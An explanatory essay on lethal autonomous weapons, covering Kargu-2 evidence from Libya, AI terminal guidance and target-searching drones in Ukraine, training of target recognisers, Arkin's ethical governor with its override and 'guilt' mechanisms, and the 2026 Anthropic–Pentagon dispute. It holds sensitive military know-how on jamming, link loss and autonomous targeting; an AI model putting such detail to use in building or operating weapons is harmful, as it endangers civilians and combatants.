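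The evidence indicates that Kargu-2s were in Libya and, less firmly, that they could attack without a link to an operator. It does not show that one selected and attacked a person by itself. If the Turkish account is right, an operator chose each target and released each drone. If the Panel is right, somebody programmed a target profile and launched the drone towards a retreating column, where some of the men may have been wounded or trying to surrender. Records from the drones or their control units might show what happened.

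STM has since promoted autonomy much more openly. In 2025 it announced a Kargu that, like the Harpy, homes in on radio emissions, and called it "fully autonomous". The company says this version can detect "all types" of radio-emitting systems, which would include a great deal of civilian equipment unless the user narrowed the profile. In May 2026, 20 Kargus under a single operator attacked targets with live warheads at a Turkish military exercise. Güleryüz, who had stressed the operator's button in 2021, now praised the "fully autonomous destruction of targets".

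STM (2026) claims that the swarm detected and classified targets autonomously during the exercise, and that its software can distinguish people from vehicles and assign drones according to their warheads. But it also calls the targets "designated", without explaining who designated them, or whether that person picked particular targets or only an area to search. A company's account of its own demonstration is weak evidence about the exercise, and no evidence about what happened in Libya six years earlier. According to STM, 15 countries now use the Kargu.

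## Drones in Ukraine that complete an attack on their own

Ukraine and Russia both use small attack drones whose software flies the last stretch to the target. A pilot has usually picked the specific target, such as a truck, on a video screen, whereas the crew that launches a Harpy does not know which radar it will find. But the pilot may lose contact with the drone before it strikes, and in a few reported cases no pilot picked a target at all. News reports often call all of these "AI drones".

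### Why jamming moved control on board

The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small craft that carries an explosive into its target. It sends live video to a pilot and receives commands by radio. An enemy can jam this link by transmitting radio noise. Jamming improves quickly. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team whose carefully tuned device was obsolete within three months. The link also tends to fail as the drone nears its target, because jammers are usually placed close to whatever they protect.

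Terminal guidance addresses this problem by moving the last part of the control loop onto the drone. While the link works, the pilot marks an object on the screen. Software on the drone then finds that object in each new video frame and steers towards it. The software needs no radio link, so the drone can finish the attack after the pilot loses the video feed.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, carrying no explosive. The pilot steered the drone with a control stick and selected a car that an employee was driving. Once the software had locked on, the pilot let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The software can take over for the last 500 metres.

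Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio noise cannot affect, so an army can keep the link to the pilot despite jamming. But the cable adds weight and reduces range and payload (Bondar, 2026, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*). An army that chooses on-board guidance instead keeps the range and payload but accepts that the pilot may be unable to intervene at the end of the attack.

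### Hit rates and numbers in use

The best available figures on hit rates come from an earlier study by Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) puts the success rate at 10 to 20 per cent for drones under manual control and 70 to 80 per cent for those that steer themselves. It adds that a target often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The two claims roughly agree, since one hit takes between six and seven drones on average at a 15 per cent success rate and 1.3 at 75 per cent.

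These figures come from a study that draws on dozens of interviews, not from a published trial. The interviews were with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in guidance modules. The standard of success is also loose, since Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The rate measures how often drones reached the object the pilot marked, not whether the pilot should have marked it.

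In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million it built that year. Bondar estimated that the military's goal for 2025 was to have AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought, or about a million (Breaking Defense, 2025). That figure does not show how many were delivered. In October 2026 Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, said that Ukraine would produce over 7 million FPV drones that year (Kakissis, 2026, *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*), a total that includes drones without guidance software. Dozens of Ukrainian units use his company's autonomous model.

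Russia seems to have made guidance standard on at least one cheap drone. Bondar reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, has basic AI functions. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, which are far more expensive loitering munitions.

### Following, proposing and searching

Reports about these drones often merge three arrangements, which leave very different choices to people.

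| Arrangement | What a person chooses | What the software does | Systems that sources name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | A particular object, on video | Tracks it and steers the drone into it | Ukraine: Lupynis-10-TFL-1, Hornet. Russia: standard Molniya; Lancet (disputed) |
| Proposing | Whether to attack an object that the software has marked | Finds and marks possible targets | Ukraine: recognition software on FPV drones; ALITA interceptors (in development) |
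| Searching | A type of target and an area | Finds, selects and attacks | Ukraine: "Terminator" test (maker's claim). Russia: V2U and an experimental Molniya (Ukrainian findings) |

Most commonly, the drone follows a target that a person has selected. A person also selects the Meteor missile's target, and the Red Cross definition would not count such a drone as an autonomous weapon. According to Bondar, the standard Molniya follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without classifying it as a tank, a car or anything else. Ukraine's Hornet, a US-developed drone, also homes in semi-autonomously. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, gives the range of drones in the Hornet's class as 30 to 200 kilometres.

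It is less certain that the Lancet can complete an attack on its own. One Russian operator has described an aid called "Ira" that "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. ZALA Aero, the manufacturer, also says Lancets have hit fast-moving naval drones. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike told CSIS that the flight path looked like that of a drone under direct human control.

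In the proposing arrangement, the software identifies a target first and the pilot has to confirm it. Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив»*, a Radio Svoboda report from October 2026, includes a remark that a pilot may not even see a target when the AI has already drawn a square round it from a kilometre away. CSIS gives the same average distance for recognition in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. If the pilot cannot make out the target himself, he can check the software's answer no better than the people in Holbrook's experiments could check the robot's.

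ALITA, a planned air-defence system, would make the person who confirms attacks responsible for more drones. РБК-Украина's *Украинские дроны получили режим "Терминатор"* reports that its 64 interceptor drones would take off automatically when the system detected a threat, and that an operator would give the final command to ram or explode. Two people would run the whole battery. Most of its targets would be uncrewed drones, but the developer also mentions helicopters.

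Some descriptions of these drones leave unclear whether a person chose the target. Ukraine's Khartiia brigade uses "Bumblebee" drones from Swift Beat, former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that their software picks out a target from a database, locks on and guides the drone to it, and that the drone works with or without a pilot. "Without a pilot" could mean that the link fails after the lock, or that nobody was there to choose the target. Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations, mentions reports of Ukrainian munitions that use force without approval in the final stage of an attack. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), she treats these as a sign that the human role is shrinking, but the description would also fit a drone that loses its link and keeps following a truck its pilot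 chose.

The same hardware may allow several arrangements, as with the Super aEgis II sentry gun. Azhnyuk told NPR that this kind of software lets a drone navigate, choose a target or fly towards one autonomously. The head of his test team said that people select the targets and that safeguards keep the drones from going rogue. Both statements come from the maker, and they are compatible if it has left target choice switched off.

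### The evidence for drones that search

In March 2025, CSIS found no fully autonomous systems on the battlefield. Three months later, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described drones that still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. Later evidence suggests that fully autonomous systems have been used, but the quality of that evidence varies.

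Wreckage provides the strongest evidence about the V2U, a Russian drone with a range of about 40 to 60 kilometres. Bondar reports that examples from June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, while those from October and November had no modem or other means of external communication. The later ones had an Nvidia computer and, reportedly, a trained image-recognition network. Nobody can choose a target for such a drone or call it off once it is in flight. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

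Bondar's account of one attack is harder to accept. In May 2025, she writes, seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. But V2Us recovered in the following two months still carried modems, so an operator may have redirected the group. *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine*, a September 2025 entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, also describes drones with no communication channels attacking groups of people, including at markets, but the entry predates the modem-free wrecks that Bondar describes.

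The best-documented case is from 6 July 2026, when a small Russian drone came down by a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Kramer reported in the New York Times that it hit a wall on its way to the station. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukrainian officers and experts who examined wreckage concluded that people had sent the drone to that station and software had then chosen the exact object to hit. The object was probably a propane tank.

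*Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* in Rzeczpospolita describes the evidence for this conclusion. The drones had no antennas for remote control, but this alone doesn't show that they chose their targets, since a drone can also fly a pre-programmed route. Investigators also read an unencrypted module that held code and pictures of terrain. Experts inferred from the code that developers had trained the system to recognise and attack particular objects, including propane tanks. The two intact drones that the New York Times reporters saw came from earlier attacks, so part of the evidence about the 6 July attack comes from similar drones. Bondar said that, if confirmed, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind, although her report in April had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U.

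Even if the finding is right, people made the choice that mattered most to the victims, which was to send an explosive to a petrol station in a city. The software chose among the objects there and then apparently missed. A pilot aiming at the same tanks would have put the same three people in danger. Letting software choose the target would matter more if it searched a whole district, because the people who launched the drone would then have chosen neither the station nor the street.

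The claim that Ukraine has used such drones rests on the word of one man, the drone-maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy. In June 2026 he said that a military unit had once sent ten of his quadcopters 3 to 5 kilometres to the front, where they switched to a "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever they found. "There is no connection to the drone at all," he told New Scientist, adding, "Everything it sees will be killed." Crooks and Liars' *Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (2026) reproduces the passage.

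According to TSN's *Как украинские дроны с ШИ впервые в истории сами решили убить оккупантов*, Kokhanovskyy was not present, and there is no video of the attack. Piloted drones that the unit sent afterwards found "several soldiers and one truck". On an active front, artillery or an ordinary drone could have hit them. The date is also uncertain. He placed the test two years earlier, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive near Bakhmut, which fits 2023 better than 2024. The defence ministry did not answer questions about the test.

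Companies at the same event said that Ukraine's government bans AI in the final stage of an interception. The ban presumably covers the decision to attack but not the steering, since a complete ban would outlaw terminal guidance, which the army buys openly. РБК-Украина quotes Major Danylo Polozhukhno, an officer of a drone battalion, as saying that drones can lock on and follow a target over the last metres, but a person gives the final command.

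### How a recogniser learns what a target is

A drone needs a target profile if it proposes targets or searches for them, but not if it only follows a marked object. The profile usually comes from training.

The Phalanx's speed limits are a written rule that its crew can read and change. To build a trained recogniser, developers instead collect and label thousands of pictures. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* gives "military truck" and "person" as typical labels. The training program then adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its answers mostly match the labels. Those numbers determine what the network labels a military truck, but engineers can only find out where it draws the boundary by testing it on more pictures.

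People may still write down part of the target profile. For the Zaporizhzhia drones, someone apparently specified propane tanks as a category to attack. What the drones classified as a propane tank depended on their training examples, which one Ukrainian expert believes came from virtual reality.

Suppose soldiers and farmers in a region drive the same pickup trucks, and a company trains its software on footage from the front, where nearly every pickup belongs to an army. If the person labelling the footage marks every pickup as a military vehicle, the software will probably match the farmers' trucks too. If she marks only those with a mounted gun, it will miss many that carry soldiers. Her labels help decide whom a drone will attack, along with the match threshold that somebody else sets later, but she may be working through several hundred clips a day and thinking only about consistency.

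Combat footage is a biased sample because pilots mostly film what they are already hunting. It may contain thousands of armoured vehicles and very few school buses, so software trained on it has few examples of the things it most needs to avoid attacking. More footage of the same kind would not correct this. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Enabled Intelligence, a company in Virginia, has added more than 500,000 hours of combat-drone video from Ukraine to a labelled library for training military AI. Its chief executive stresses that the footage is real, not simulated. Real footage should help the software handle smoke, mud and bad weather, but it would still show few civilians because few are at the front line.

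Ukrainian companies mostly work on a smaller scale. CSIS describes small models that run on cheap chips and are trained on data from social media, the defence ministry or a company's own battlefield operations. Developers often retrain a public model, then have to keep updating it because the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys. A drone that a unit tested in March may therefore identify different objects as targets in June, even with the same name and camera.

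Bode argues that looking only for a "human in the loop" at the end of the process draws attention away from the earlier work of programmers and labellers, whose choices also carry moral weight. Her point applies most strongly to drones that search for targets. When a pilot can see the target clearly, the labeller has less influence, because the pilot can reject a bad match.

In the NPR test, the software locked on to a battered civilian car because a pilot had chosen it. It would have done the same on a real road, where only the pilot could have known who was driving. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. That is a great advantage for an army short of people, but such brief training does not teach soldiers to tell a military supply truck from a civilian van.

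### When the link is gone

According to CSIS, Ukrainian operators can override the drone's autonomous functions as long as the link holds. A pilot who has approved an attack can still call it off until shortly before impact. If jamming cuts the link, the drone can continue the attack and the pilot can no longer stop it, even to spare the driver of a truck that the jammer was meant to protect.

How much this matters depends partly on how long the drone flies alone. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* puts the distance it flies alone at 100 to 1,000 metres. At an assumed speed of 20 metres a second, that takes 5 to 50 seconds, and the Lupynis would cover its 500 metres in 25. In 25 seconds, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels almost 350 metres, and a person has time to climb out of a vehicle and raise both hands.

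**The tracker may shift to another object.** When two similar vans pass each other, or smoke briefly hides one, the software can pick up the wrong van. CSIS mentions difficulty with fast-moving and camouflaged targets. The drone then attacks something nobody selected, although its design leaves selection to a person. A tracker like the standard Molniya's, which follows contrast and movement, cannot detect the mistake. A trained recogniser might detect it if the new object were an animal, but a second van would still match. If the link were up, the pilot would see the marker jump and could correct it.

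The target may surrender after the pilot selects it. Soldiers in this war do surrender to drones. CSIS opens its study with a Russian prisoner who says he saw no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered, "only drones". A pilot watching the video can recognise raised hands, but tracking software follows the same shape whether its arms are up or down. The pilot's original choice may therefore have been entirely lawful, but the legal basis for the attack no longer exists by the time of impact.

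Civilians may come near the target after the drone takes over. The truck it is attacking may stop beside a bus queue, or a child may run out of a house. The pilot would probably have broken off the attack but can no longer do so.

Gunners cannot recall an artillery shell in flight either, but it lands at the place they chose. A tracking drone follows its target, so if the pilot selects a truck and the driver turns into a market, the drone will explode there.

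There is also a humanitarian case for guidance. Without it, a drone that loses its link may crash in an unintended place with its explosive still on board. If the CSIS figures are even roughly right, guided attacks also need far fewer drones per target, which means fewer stray explosions. In most attacks nothing important changes during the last 25 seconds, and the software carries out the pilot's choice better than the pilot could over a jammed radio link, but it does worse in the minority of attacks where the pilot would have changed his mind.

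Azhnyuk makes a broader argument for automation. He told NPR that if Russia lets AI make decisions in microseconds and Ukraine insists on human control that takes minutes or hours, then "we've lost". This is a serious argument for automating defenses against fast attacks, and it resembles the case for the Phalanx. It is a weaker argument for letting a strike drone choose its own target, because in his company's test the pilot chose the target before handing over control, and the drone still completed the attack without him.

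Designers can limit the damage from a lost link by making a drone break off when its tracking is uncertain, instead of diving at the nearest likely object. Commanders can limit it by requiring pilots to hand over control closer to the target. If the handover happens at 100 metres, the pilot's information is only about five seconds old on impact, but the link has to survive closer to the enemy's jammers, and more drones will fail to reach the target. A unit attacking armour in an empty field may reasonably hand over at a kilometre, but on a road that villagers still use, its commander would have to require a later handover and accept losing more drones.

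## Arkin's proposal for an ethical check before the weapon fires

A drone that has lost its radio link keeps flying at the truck its pilot chose, even if the driver has climbed out and raised his hands. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a remedy long before the war in Ukraine. A second program on the weapon would check each attack against encoded rules and would block those that broke them. He set out the design in a 2007 technical report and a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. In *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Schneier (2008) calls the 117-page report fascinating. The US Army Research Office funded the work with a three-year grant of $300,000, according to Communications of the ACM.

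The report's abstract, which FoAM's *robot ethics* reproduces, recommends four components. The ethical governor blocks unlawful attacks after the robot's ordinary software has proposed them. Arkin named it after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. A second component builds the same legal limits into the ordinary software from the start. The ethical adaptor restricts the robot after it has done unexpected harm, and the responsibility advisor tells operators what they are responsible for.

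### The rule for firing

The robot's main controller is an ordinary hybrid, with fast feedback loops and a slower planner. Within it, a behaviour b is a function that maps a stimulus s from the sensors to a response r, so r = b(s). A stimulus includes a class and a certainty, such as "combatant, 0.9". If the response would use lethal force, it must pass the governor before it reaches the actuators.

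Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the check as a test against two lists. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, a military's own orders about when its forces may fire. The obligations come only from the rules of engagement, and specify what the robot must attack on this mission. Let F1, F2 and so on mean that a particular prohibition applies to the proposed attack, and O1, O2 and so on that a particular obligation does. The governor lets the attack go ahead only if

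(certainty ≥ threshold) AND NOT (F1 OR F2 OR …) AND (O1 OR O2 OR …).

The robot may attack only if no prohibition forbids the attack and at least one obligation requires it. If the attack fails this test, the governor substitutes inaction or an acceptable alternative and notifies the planner and the operator. If an earlier target has since surrendered or is wounded, the robot holds fire and requests that friendly forces take the person prisoner.

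Requiring an obligation to fire is unusual, since the law only requires that an attack be permissible. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) want this requirement because it ties every shot to an order that one person wrote for that mission and another accepted.

If an obligation is missing from its list, the robot spares a target that its commander wanted to attack, but if a prohibition is missing, the robot may fire, because nothing else in the formula makes up for the omission. Arkin's team kept machine learning out of the ethical components and gave each rule a plain-language description. A lawyer can check the rules by reading these descriptions, but can't check in the same way the recognition software that classifies people as combatants.

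### The proportionality step

The law also forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the expected military advantage. In Arkin's prototype, each target has a level of military necessity from 1 to 5. At level 1 the governor allows no harm to civilians, at level 2 low harm, at levels 3 and 4 medium harm, and at level 5 high harm. The governor starts with the most effective weapon on board and searches for the release position that would destroy the target with the least estimated harm. If the harm still exceeds the limit, it tries the next weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot does not fire.

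In one simulation, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment block and a parked taxi. The governor found a position from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it approved the attack because the necessity level allowed some civilian deaths. The aircraft also carried Hellfire missiles, which have a far smaller blast, but the algorithm would have tried them only if the bomb had exceeded the limit. It minimises harm only for the first acceptable weapon, so it may miss a less harmful attack with another. The designers gave the bomb a 90 per cent chance of success against such a convoy and the Hellfire 20 per cent, which is some reason to prefer the bomb. But they chose that preference when they wrote the search order, and all their numbers were hypothetical.

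### Fighters at a cemetery

In September 2006 the Associated Press reported that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. Arkin's team based a simulation on the event. An uncrewed aircraft flies a fixed route with orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside marked zones. Its controller proposes an attack on every enemy it identifies, so when it finds fighters at a funeral in a cemetery inside one of the zones, it proposes to fire.

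People supply or shape every input to the governor, which first converts the incoming data into statements: the software has identified the target, the target is a group of fighters, it is inside the zone, and it is near a cultural landmark. The governor then compares these statements with its rules. One rule prohibits attacking an identified target near a cultural landmark, so the governor blocks the attack and gives that rule as the reason.

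| What the governor needs to know | Where the information comes from | Who shapes it |
|---|---|---|
| These people are enemy fighters | Recognition software | Its developers, and whoever sets the certainty threshold |
| They are inside the attack zone | Navigation data and a map | The planners who draw the zone |
| They are near a landmark | A map | Whoever lists the cemetery and defines "near" |
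| Attacks near landmarks are forbidden | The list of prohibitions | The lawyers and programmers who encode the law |
| Groups of fighters must be attacked | The list of obligations | Whoever writes the mission's rules of engagement |

The governor blocks the attack because somebody marked the cemetery on a map. None of its inputs involves recognising a funeral, so this prohibition would not apply if the same men were burying a friend in an unmarked field. The rule also has no exception for a mortar team that sets up among the graves. It is described as a ban on attacking cultural property, but its logical form bans attacks on anyone nearby, so whoever translated the law into logic changed it. This change makes the robot more cautious, but another translation error could make it less cautious.

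The scenario also assumes that the software has correctly identified the fighters, which is the hardest part in practice. It shows that, given correct facts, the governor's logic reaches the intended answer, the same one people reached in 2006 without it.

### What operators sign and what they can override

The responsibility advisor works mostly before the mission. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, which the system verifies. They choose from missions a superior has already approved. The advisor then shows the mission's obligations one at a time, with related cases from the news, and the operator must accept each obligation. It does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

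During the mission, an operator can stop an attack at once from the console. To force an attack that the governor has blocked, two authorised people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must each send a separate coded message. The operator must first read an explanation of each rule the attack would break and tick it off. The system logs the override and reports it to military lawyers and international authorities, which few governments seem likely to accept. Arkin and colleagues say it may be wiser to leave out this kind of override, so that the system can err only by not firing.

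Both overrides work as an "exclusive or", which reverses whatever the governor has decided. This is a risky way to build a stop button. If an operator pressed it to prevent a shot just after the governor had withdrawn permission by itself, the reversal would restore permission unless the two-person check caught it. The Patriot officer whose order unexpectedly launched a missile had a similar problem.

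To test the advisor, an experimenter played an untrained user and confirmed that it displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. The team left it to later experiments to test whether real operators obey the law better after seeing them. An operator who has ticked the same boxes many times may well stop reading them, and the record would not show that.

### The adaptor and its "guilt" variable

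After an attack, the ethical adaptor compares the harm the governor predicted with the harm the robot or nearby troops observe. If the observed harm is greater, the adaptor raises a number that represents guilt. Arkin's team stresses that the robot feels nothing. As the number rises, the adaptor disables the robot's weapons one class at a time, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, it disables all of them until people have reviewed the mission, although the robot can still do reconnaissance.

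The formula is guilt = a × (weighted harm − the robot's threshold), where a is smaller for more important missions. In a published example, the robot drops a bomb after predicting no civilian harm. The bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building. With a at 0.75 and leaving out the threshold, the calculation is

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75,

out of a maximum of 100. The 2 stands for the dead civilians, the 50 for deaths beyond the permitted level, and the 25 for damage beyond it. Nearly all the guilt therefore comes from exceeding the limits. If the mission had allowed the same two deaths and the same damage, the total would be 1.5. The designers chose these weights arbitrarily, for illustration, but any version needs somebody to choose them.

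The adaptor also depends on the robot surviving its own attack. A Harpy or an FPV drone is destroyed when it attacks, so its adaptor could be useful only if it somehow transmitted its adjustments to other drones.

### Whether robots could be more lawful than soldiers

Arkin proposes this check because people behave badly in war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he does not expect any robot to be perfectly ethical, but he is convinced that robots can behave more ethically than soldiers. He cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Surgeon General's office, in which about 10 per cent reported mistreating noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging property needlessly. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Angry soldiers were about twice as likely to mistreat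 noncombatants. A robot does not feel anger or seek revenge for a dead friend. It also has no need to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure.

The survey shows that people fall short of ethical standards, mostly in ways less serious than killing, but it contains no evidence about machines. The argument about self-protection is stronger. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could not safely wait, but an army might risk losing an uncrewed battery to allow more time to identify an aircraft.

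Arkin's team also simulated an incident from a video in which an Apache helicopter fires on three insurgents planting a bomb. Two die, and the pilot is then told to kill the third, who is wounded. In a case like this, a governor could prevent a probable crime, provided it recognised that the man was wounded.

Fear and anger explain fewer of the accidents with the Phalanx, the Patriot and Aegis. The crews of the Yūgiri and the Gettysburg acted on wrong or missing information, and a robot without fear or anger would have fired too if it had the same information. Arkin does have an answer for the Vincennes, whose crew may have interpreted the data to fit the attack they expected. He argues that designers can build software that does not discard contradictory evidence in this way and that combines information from more sources than a person can.

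### Sharkey's objections and Arkin's answers

Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, has "grave doubts" about the project. In *Killing Made Easy*, he points out that a rule such as "if civilian, do not shoot" works only if the computer has a usable definition of "civilian". The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian, in effect, as anyone who is not a combatant. A robot's sensors may detect a person, but whether that person is a fighter often depends on their intentions, which people infer from subtle cues. Sharkey's examples include children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. The second is very close to Arkin's own scenario, in which the system relied on a map entry instead of understanding the scene. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the same difficulty, that the robot has to classify a situation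 correctly before any ethical rule can help.

Arkin and colleagues concede much of this. They assume that the robot can identify targets accurately, but say that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expect robots to become better at it than people eventually, because robots can carry more kinds of sensor, process data faster and draw on many vantage points. When the robot's certainty is below the threshold, it can move to get a better view instead of firing. This fits well with the 1977 protocol, under which a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt.

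But a threshold catches only the errors to which the software assigns low confidence. If it classifies a water tanker as a missile launcher with high confidence, the threshold won't stop the attack. The loitering munition in the earlier example matched 9 military vehicles and about 10 civilian ones. Suppose a governor blocks attacks near hospitals and schools, and a third of each group is near one. That leaves 6 military vehicles and about 6.6 civilian ones. Sparing about three civilian vehicles is well worth doing, but each remaining match is as likely to be wrong as before. Like the Patriot crew, the governor would need independent information to improve those odds.

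Sharkey's other main objection is that no known measure can weigh civilian lives against military advantage. He argues that the legal test of "excessive" harm does not specify a limit, and that commanders apply it by subjective judgement. Arkin's prototype can turn proportionality into code only because its designers decided in advance how much harm each level of necessity would justify. The software contains no justification for accepting medium harm at level 3 but not at level 2. A commander looking at a convoy can consider what it is about to do and whether the attack could wait an hour, which the designers could not do when they set these limits.

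This defeats the idea that the governor judges proportionality for itself. It is a weaker objection to a more modest use, in which a commander judges each attack and the governor enforces a maximum. Other people can question a written limit before anyone dies, which is harder to do with a commander's hunch. Sharkey thinks the work's real value would be in adding safety constraints to armed robots. He objects to words like "humane" and fears that military public relations could use the idea of a "robot soldier with a conscience" to calm opposition.

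He also replies that a robot without anger has no sympathy either. Arkin and colleagues answer that the laws of war already contain a good deal of compassion, for example towards civilians and the wounded, so a robot that obeys them shows compassion in its conduct. That is a fair answer where the law forbids an attack, but it doesn't cover a soldier who could lawfully shoot and decides not to.

*Robots and Respect* takes a position between the two. It accepts that the case for autonomous targeting is stronger in some restricted settings than critics usually admit, but still finds something ethically wrong with it. The Harpy's radar profile suggests one such setting, because identifying a radar does not require guessing what a person intends. Sharkey (2012) has argued for prohibition. In an essay on The World's website, Arkin (2013) writes that he does not advocate robots as weapons of war,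 and that he wants a public debate even if it ends in an outright ban.

### Tests since 2009

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that researchers generally credit Arkin's team with the first implementation of explicit ethical reasoning in a machine. The system ran in a simulator, and according to Communications of the ACM, it was unclear when, "if ever", the Pentagon intended to use it.

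The idea also spread beyond weapons. In a collection from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017), Arkin describes a governor for a small humanoid robot that steps in when relations between a Parkinson's patient and a caregiver deteriorate. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School tested ethical constraints for undersea vehicles, which had to complete a search while avoiding forbidden areas. A group in Bristol gave two small humanoids a layer that predicts the consequences of proposed actions and can suggest better ones. Arkin still called the field very early basic research and thought use in battle was "likely a decade or two away".

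*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) mentions newer governors that combine learned estimates of risk with explicit rules about obligations. It proposes scoring a machine's whole course of behaviour instead of single actions, and keeping a running total of deviations called "mechanical guilt". Arkin's adaptor also kept a running total, though a much cruder one.

Arkin has moved towards testing weapons before their use. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes work with the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. DARPA, the agency that once sponsored Shakey, funds the work under a contract whose number suggests it dates from the 2025 fiscal year. The researchers plan to run an autonomous weapon through many simulated versions of a mission, including the old one with the convoy, the hospital and the taxi, and give it a readiness score. A score of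 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it just complies with the law, and higher numbers mean it exceeds the legal requirements. Letters mark additional merits, such as deliberate efforts to reduce civilian casualties.

The paper reports no scores for any actual weapon, and neither it nor Arkin's 2017 chapter describes a governor on a weapon in service. The governor leaves the decision to activate a weapon to people, and a readiness score could help a commander make it. But the score will be only as good as the simulated missions, and a military lawyer still has to define what counts as a 1.

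## Large AI models and the Pentagon contracts of 2026

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, fell out with the AI company Anthropic because Anthropic would not let the military use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's rival OpenAI signed an agreement with the department and argued that its models could not end up in such weapons, because they run in data centres and not on drones. If OpenAI is right, we can tell whether a model decides to use force by finding out where it runs.

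Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT are large language models, neural networks that developers train on enormous amounts of text. Unlike the recognition software in a drone, a single model can summarise intelligence reports, write code and answer questions about a photograph.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on documents the outlet sued to obtain, reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to "warfighting". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he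 gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to let Anthropic's models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and engage targets with no human in the loop. His objection to the weapons was mainly about reliability. He thought they might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's most capable models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but it had not accepted.

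The statement contains no test results, so readers have to take the claim largely on trust. The claim also applies to only one kind of software. A Harpy fits Amodei's definition of a fully autonomous weapon, but it matches radar pulses to a stored library and does not need a language model.

The two exceptions still allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in many ways. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's existing military uses, and a week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas" and not operational decisions. Claude could therefore help find targets as long as it did not run the whole attack. It apparently helped find targets in the bombing of Iran. The Intercept relays a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude there,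 including for "target identification", after Hegseth had banned it. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon held that defence software must be available for "all lawful purposes". A good argument for this position is that a government answers to voters and courts for how it fights, so a company's terms of service are an odd place to decide how the military may use software. Amodei himself wrote that military decisions belong to the department.

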